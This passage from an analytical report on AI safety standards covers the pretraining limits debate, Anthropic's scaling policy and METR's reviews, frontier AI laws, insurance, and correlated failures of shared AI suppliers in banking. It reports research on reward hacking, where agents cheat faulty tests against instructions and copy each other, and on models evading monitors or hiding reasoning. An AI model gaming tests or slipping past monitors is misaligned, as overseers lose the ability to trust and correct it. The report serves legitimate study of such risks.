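Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training amplifies the mistake. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to flawed environments.

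As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, he gives misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later training stages together. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores are 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise a test. It is also only indirect. A direct test would compare two equally capable models, one that gained its capability mostly through pretraining and one that relied more on reinforcement learning.

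OpenAI worries that a strongly pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor can't read it. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found such a trend, but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training is riskier, and a limit on only one stage would favour one answer before anyone has settled the question.

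### The missing link to failure

Both proxies, training compute and perplexity, have a measurable quantity, which is one of the four ingredients of a standard. Compute also has a workable method, although people dispute what to count, and legislators have set thresholds for it, but only to decide whom the rules cover. Perplexity has a method that works within one company, but no shared test text and no threshold.

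Neither training compute nor perplexity comes with a definition of failure. Engineers on the North American grid know that relays usually begin to disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, but nobody can say what happens at a log-perplexity of 0.70. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Cotra welcomed perplexity as a natural basis for limits, but she and her METR colleagues also found that the faster fall in loss had not brought an equal acceleration in capability scores, according to 机器之心. So even the relationship between loss and general capability is unstable, and relating capability to harm would be a further step.

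Altman and Brockman point to a possible definition of failure, because they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers could take models with different losses, train them to misbehave in known ways, and record how often a monitor catches them. The limit would be the loss at which the catch rate drops below an agreed figure. This limit would change whenever monitors improved or developers changed their reinforcement learning, so someone would have to repeat the experiment often. If tests are that frequent, a regulator might as well use the catch rate itself and keep perplexity as an early warning.

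Kaplan proposes a similar alternative, which would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Stein-Perlman doubts that any limit on finished models would be enough, because developers would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited and could advance very quickly once the limit lifted.

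## Safety frameworks written by AI developers and the laws that rely on them

Nobody has agreed on a number that marks when an AI model becomes dangerous, so the leading developers write their own thresholds, mostly in words, and publish them in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each developer names the capabilities that worry it, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and states which safeguards apply when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since required such documents by law.

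### How one framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers.

| Danger | Threshold, in brief | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filter dangerous requests and answers, pay people to find weaknesses, protect the model from theft |
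| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for one of the few specialists such a project would need | Extend the same protections to more uses, advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend | People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it |
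| Automated research | The model could replace the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles because of automation | Keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, attempt much stronger security |

Only the threshold for automated research includes numbers. A model crosses it if it could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of each unit of compute, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

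That definition is precise, but it has no test method. Applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of the increase came from extra staff and chips instead. The result also depends on the measure chosen, because a faster fall in pretraining loss need not bring an equal acceleration in capability scores.

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on risks that other developers create anyway.

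### A disputed threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

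Anthropic changed the threshold before its next decision. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

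METR had extensive access to private data for this review. Even so, METR explains in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Outsiders can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors.

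Under the July policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and they or the trust decide whether the omissions are serious. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object, which provides some protection. METR reviewed this report even though the policy did not require an outside review.

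Ordinary capability tests would not have settled the matter either. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but METR needed harder tasks to show this by testing alone.

### What the three laws require

Frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for all three laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

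No such standardised protocols exist yet for most of the important risks, so the code of practice sets out a process instead. A developer that signs the code writes a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

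California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. The final version of New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final amendments removed this outcome-based requirement.

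| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A framework, and a risk report on each model | A framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office, with public summaries where needed | The public, with redactions; the state also gets summaries of risks from internal use | The public, with redactions, and a new state office |
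| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators under the code | The attorney general; no compulsory audit | The new office and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
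| Status in late 2026 | Duties since August 2025; the Act let the Commission fine developers from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer with a turnover of 10 billion could be fined up to 300 million in Europe, while California could seek one million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of that turnover.

California can penalise a developer for failing to publish its framework, breaking it, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or not reporting an incident, but not for choosing a weak threshold. A company can comply by promising little and doing it, but would break the law if it promised more and fell short. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the framework.

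Anthropic's policy says the company meets laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for being the first to create a weaker framework of this kind, which he says contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Calvin and Amodei can both be right, because a company may sincerely want strict rules for everyone and still avoid legally binding itself to stricter ones than its rivals face.

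### The commitment to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations by itself.

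Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The second was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

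Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did build and activate costly biological safeguards under the old policy. But the promise to pause would have been the hardest to keep, and the company withdrew it before the higher levels tested it. Anthropic's argument about competitors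 is an argument for rules that bind all developers. The company accepts this, and says outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day it changed its framework, so the law would not have prevented the change.

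### Fast revisions and useful admissions

Developers can revise a framework quickly, which is one of the main arguments for this approach. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while a European standard can take most of a year to go from public enquiry to citation. Fast revision lets a company drop a test that no longer works, but also move a threshold as its models approach it. An outsider may find it hard to tell which of these a revision has done.

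The other advantage is the record of departures from safeguards, since Anthropic's policy requires each report to discuss cases where the company didn't follow the safeguards it had described. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the August report disclosed an 11-month lapse in the filters against bioweapons, which were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes further admissions, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a case of training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

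People who write standards need this kind of evidence, just as grid engineers needed recordings of faults that did not cause a blackout. But Anthropic also had to downgrade a verdict from its February report. The report was careful but still gave too favourable a picture, as did many safety plans at American meat plants.

### METR's October review

The most direct test of the process so far concerns the third danger in the policy, sabotage by a misaligned model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

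METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. It thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

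Under Anthropic's policy, a case for safety may rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible, but will later need evidence about monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's own tendencies. The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every release, and METR had already failed in June to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The other evidence therefore has to be ready before this argument fails.

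In the review, outside experts found a safety argument inadequate, but neither the policy nor SB 53 specifies what must happen next. Anthropic's executives still make the final decision. California's penalties for false statements about risk don't cover an argument that is merely weak. In Europe, the AI Office could in principle demand more from the developer, but it would have to judge the argument without an agreed test.

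### Independent evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators station inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information, as it did in November.

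Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job. The terms of METR's earlier work support part of this criticism. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) worked unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

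METR has published disagreements, which suggests that it does not simply approve what it sees, but publishing them does not give it the power to stop anything. It has also shown that one assessor can examine several companies, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims, because they are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risks instead, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could check the evaluators. Doing this research before auditing seems the right order if the aim is a technical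 standard, but it depends on disclosure. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Government assessors can also lack independence. A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which officials use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE assess the models instead, because they don't depend on developers for money.

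### Licensing and the draft federal bill

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

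Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

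Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, the Frontier Act. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for federal action while apparently preventing states from blocking dangerous models. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the Frontier Act in some respects and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the company's overall record.

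The dispute is largely about who has to prove what, and METR's October findings show why this matters so much when tests are poor. If a developer had to prove that its model was safe to get a licence, a report that is "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment would probably fail. But if the government had to prove imminent catastrophe to block the model, the same evidence would not be enough, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. The burden of proof matters much less on the power grid, where engineers can measure a shortfall in frequency response.

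### Insurance tied to standards

Insurers could put pressure on developers and their customers without waiting for Congress. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers ask which standards a customer's AI agents have met and use the audit reports when deciding whether to offer cover. Industry bodies would write prescriptive standards for agents and accredit the auditors, and governments could recognise the standards that work. Insurers set a precedent in 1894 when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Its successors wrote the standards UL 1741 for inverters and UL 4600 for driverless cars.

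Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI changes too fast for that. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago would involve agents that could complete tasks only a sixty-fourth as long. Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores instead. It is still unclear whether the tests predict harm, but an insurer that relies on a bad test loses its own money, so it has a reason to replace the test.

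Insurers do not always notice risks in time. They failed to price the main causes of New Zealand's leaky houses. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's market in London think their customers manage AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reports mature governance of autonomous agents. Several of the proposal's contributors work for insurers and brokers, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI, so they have a commercial interest in the market they describe. They still expect ordinary policies to cover only part of the risk. For the worst cases they look to catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and possibly a mutual insurer for frontier developers, partly because three companies' models underlie more than 80 per cent of deployments and one defect could bring claims from many customers at once.

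## AI failures that strike many organisations at once

A defect in a widely used AI model could disrupt banks, hospitals and shops on the same day, much as shared inverter settings made solar plants in California fail together. An AI resilience standard would therefore have to define failure for a group of organisations as well as for a single one.

A shared AI service can fail its customers in three ways. It may be unavailable, so that a bank's software gets no response. It may be visibly faulty, for example when an update makes it return garbled text or reject every loan application. Or it may be wrong in the same way everywhere without anyone noticing, for example by underrating the risk of one type of borrower at fifty banks.

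| | Unavailable | Visibly faulty | Silently wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | No usable answer within a set time | Answers fail a check that the customer already runs | Answers pass every check but are wrong |
| Quantity | Hours of service lost | Hours and transactions until the customer stops using it | Wrong decisions across all customers |
| Test method | Cut the connection and time the recovery | Insert known faults and time the response | None unless somebody knows the right answers |
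| Threshold | Longest tolerable interruption | The same, plus a limit on bad transactions | Nobody has agreed on one |

Rule-writers could set a binding limit on outages now, and probably one on visible faults. A limit on silent errors would be harder to set because customers would need an easy way to find the right answer, and if they had one, they would soon notice the errors.

### Why a backup may fail too

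Suppose two AI systems each fail on 1 per cent of days. If p is that probability and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and both systems fail on the same day with probability 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. If ρ is 0.5, that probability is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or about 0.005, which is once every 200 days. A company that bought the second system as a backup and assumed independent failures would then see both fail together about 50 times as often as it expected.

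If several organisations use AI systems that each fail on 1 per cent of days, a regulator who tests the systems separately cannot tell whether they fail on the same days. A standard that sets a maximum failure rate for each system does not limit how often they fail together.

The effect is larger for a whole industry. Imagine ten banks that each lose their AI service on 1 per cent of days, half the time because of a fault that stops all ten. The correlation between any two banks' outages is then about 0.5. All ten lose service together about once every 200 days. If their failures were independent, the chance of that happening on a given day would be 1 in 10^20. The average number of banks without service on a given day is the same in both cases.

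### Different models, same mistakes

Buying a backup from a different developer may not prevent this, because when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random guessing.

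These percentages are more relevant to silent errors than the ρ in the formula, which also depends on how often both models are wrong. A customer who compares two models' answers knows that at least one is wrong if they disagree, but can't detect the error if both make the same mistake. On Helm, a comparison would therefore miss about 60 per cent of the cases in which both models were wrong.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate from their regression for Helm that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The figure rises to about 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points on Helm, but nearly 7 on the other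 leaderboard.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can attract every model, and if the answer key is wrong, models that choose the right answer will appear to share an error. Errors in the key would distort results most for the best models, which make few real mistakes. Multiple-choice exams are also a limited guide to how models perform at work inside a bank.

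Models' errors overlapped even more in a more specialised test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

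Using one AI model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct.

### When agreement is a failure

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same model to make decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent would get none.

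Random choice is an odd standard for recruitment, though, because twenty perfect recruiters would also interview the same quarter of applicants and reject everyone else. Identical rejections can only be called a failure if someone knows which applicants deserved an interview. Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison, and they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

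Theorists also disagree about who loses from monoculture. Kim and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which monoculture can harm the firms that share a model. They also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that it can help applicants on average, because about the same number of people get jobs and those with offers have more to choose from. A limit on agreement between models could therefore forbid some harmless or even useful behaviour.

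### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also learn the same mistake by seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

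In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

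Catching cheats gave limited protection. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record. Warnings worked better, with cheating reaching only 12 per cent after three rounds when the honest agents in the networks told others about the faulty test. These results suggest that a company should remove rejected work from the shared record and explain why it was wrong, although Vaid did not test the two measures together.

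These results are strong, but the setting was narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All the agents in the networks ran the same OpenAI model, and none cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In smaller tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so nobody yet knows which mix of models would stop cheating from spreading.

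An agent can pass every test alone and still behave differently in a group, which is a problem for a standard. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety evaluations. Someone would still have to decide what that work should contain and how large the group should be.

### A limit on disruption

Financial regulators have found a way to limit the damage from outages without predicting their causes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Since March 2022, both have required firms to list their important business services, such as payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm can tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time, and a firm can add other measures, such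 as the number of payments it fails to process.

The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for asset managers. After six hours without the service, clients can no longer settle their trades. After eight, damage to its reputation threatens the firm's survival. The firm would set an outage limit of six hours for the FCA, which looks at harm to clients, and eight for the PRA, and it would meet both by preparing to recover within six.

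Firms must assume that disruption will happen, and the PRA tells them not to consider "the cause or probability of disruption" when they set a tolerance. They can therefore apply the rule without a theory of how a supplier fails. A bank can test itself by removing the supplier and timing how long customers go without the service. The result is equally useful whether the supplier suffers a software bug, a cyberattack or bankruptcy. It would also cover political causes that no engineer could have predicted from the models, such as the American export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two of them in June 2026.

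The central requirement of the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* is outcome-based, because a firm must be able to stay within its tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption. SYSC 15A also sets process-based requirements. Firms must identify the people, technology and suppliers behind each service, test their plans, correct weaknesses and keep the records for at least six years. The FCA expects tests to include the loss of a critical supplier. A bank that outsources a service remains responsible for it.

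Firms choose their own tolerances, so they have a reason to choose generous ones, but they must justify the figures in writing and have their boards approve them. Supervisors can challenge a bank's choice, which is easier than judging the accuracy of an AI system because an hour means the same at every bank. Regulators and firms still have to agree on which disruptions are plausible, much as NERC has to decide which power losses are credible. The PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, which could become important if banks adopt AI quickly.

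### Visible faults and the limits of checking

The British rules also cover a service that keeps running but produces bad results. According to the PRA, a service with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance even if customers can still use it. A firm may do better to suspend a service than to continue with data it cannot trust. This comes close to a rule for faulty AI, provided the bank notices the fault.

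Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and an update makes 1 per cent of them wrong. Staff recheck 50 decisions a day, chosen at random, and always recognise an error. The chance that they find at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. The chance reaches 95 per cent after six days, by which time the system has made about 600 wrong decisions. The tolerance should therefore include a limit on the number of wrong decisions as well as a time limit.

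Whether a fault is visible depends partly on who checks the work. Suppose the bank replaces its staff with a second AI model that makes the same mistake in 60 per cent of the faulty cases. The bank would need about 15 days to reach the same 95 per cent chance, and the number of wrong decisions would rise to 1,500. If the second model always made the same mistake, the bank would never find the fault this way.

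### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed Microsoft Windows computers at many organisations at once, because they had all installed the same software. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million machines worldwide and cost banks an estimated $1.15 billion.

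The FCA's review, *CrowdStrike outage*, found "minimal consumer harm" from the disruption at British financial firms. Firms that had identified what each important service depended on could decide which systems to restore first. Those that had rehearsed losing several services at once also benefited. Neither kind of preparation required firms to predict a faulty security update.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The FCA was judging the effect of its own rules, and it does not say how many firms stayed within their tolerances or compare firms that had prepared well with similar firms that had not. Firms also had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances, so the regime was only partly in place when the outage happened. The failure was also easy to notice because computers crashed.

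The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them and to release them to one group of users at a time. Banks may not be able to do this with AI they buy as an online service. The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the consortium's members discussed in February how little control firms may have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice. They saw this as a possible source of correlated risk.

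The duties and the control can therefore fall on different companies. Covino noted in his CEPA article that Delta Air Lines faced investigations and lawsuits over the flights it cancelled during the outage, but he expected CrowdStrike to avoid legal consequences. An impact tolerance gives a bank a strong reason to prepare for a supplier's mistakes, but it does not require the supplier to make fewer.

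### Suppliers that many banks share

British and European regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. Outside companies caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

DORA has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and EU supervisors used these to identify the most important suppliers, based on how much the financial system relied on each one and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19 companies in November 2025. Supervisors can inspect these companies, demand information and make recommendations, and the law provides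 for fines in some circumstances.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future. One official said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme, but there is no timetable.

Britain took longer to reach the same stage. HM Treasury (2024) traces its scheme to 2017, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk. Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but they applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee,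 complained that the powers were "sitting unused".

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. These companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) adds that they must submit yearly self-assessments. None of the four is a specialist AI developer. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

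Direct supervision matters because the industry can fail even if every bank passes its own test. Suppose one AI supplier has half the market, a rival has a quarter, and the larger supplier's customers all plan to switch to the rival in an emergency. Any one bank could switch in an afternoon, but if they all switched at once, the rival's workload would triple. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that the consortium had already listed capacity limits and dependence on a few suppliers among its main concerns in October 2025.

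In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that authorities should expect simultaneous disruption at several firms to be more likely. She asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have planned since 2022. Either could become an outcome-based requirement.

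She was less definite about AI agents that trade. If many respond in the same way to the same event, they could make a market panic worse, and she suggested exploring a way to stop trading across the market. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, also warned about reliance on similar models, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The evidence on herding is mixed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that simple learning algorithms coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable.

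### A sample requirement for losing an AI supplier

A rule for the loss of an AI supplier fits NERC's four-part template fairly easily.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Each bank that uses an outside company's AI model to deliver an important business service |
| Under what conditions | when the bank and all the supplier's other customers lose access without warning, at the bank's busiest time of year, |
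| Shall do what | shall restore the service within its approved impact tolerance, without relying on that supplier, |
| To achieve what result | so that customers can use the service again before the interruption endangers them, the bank or the financial system. |

To test this, an observer could disconnect the model from a realistic copy of the bank's system without telling the staff when. The observer would measure how long the bank takes to clear the backlog and return to its normal volume of work. A copy is safer than the live system, and the PRA does not want tests to create a material risk of disruption.

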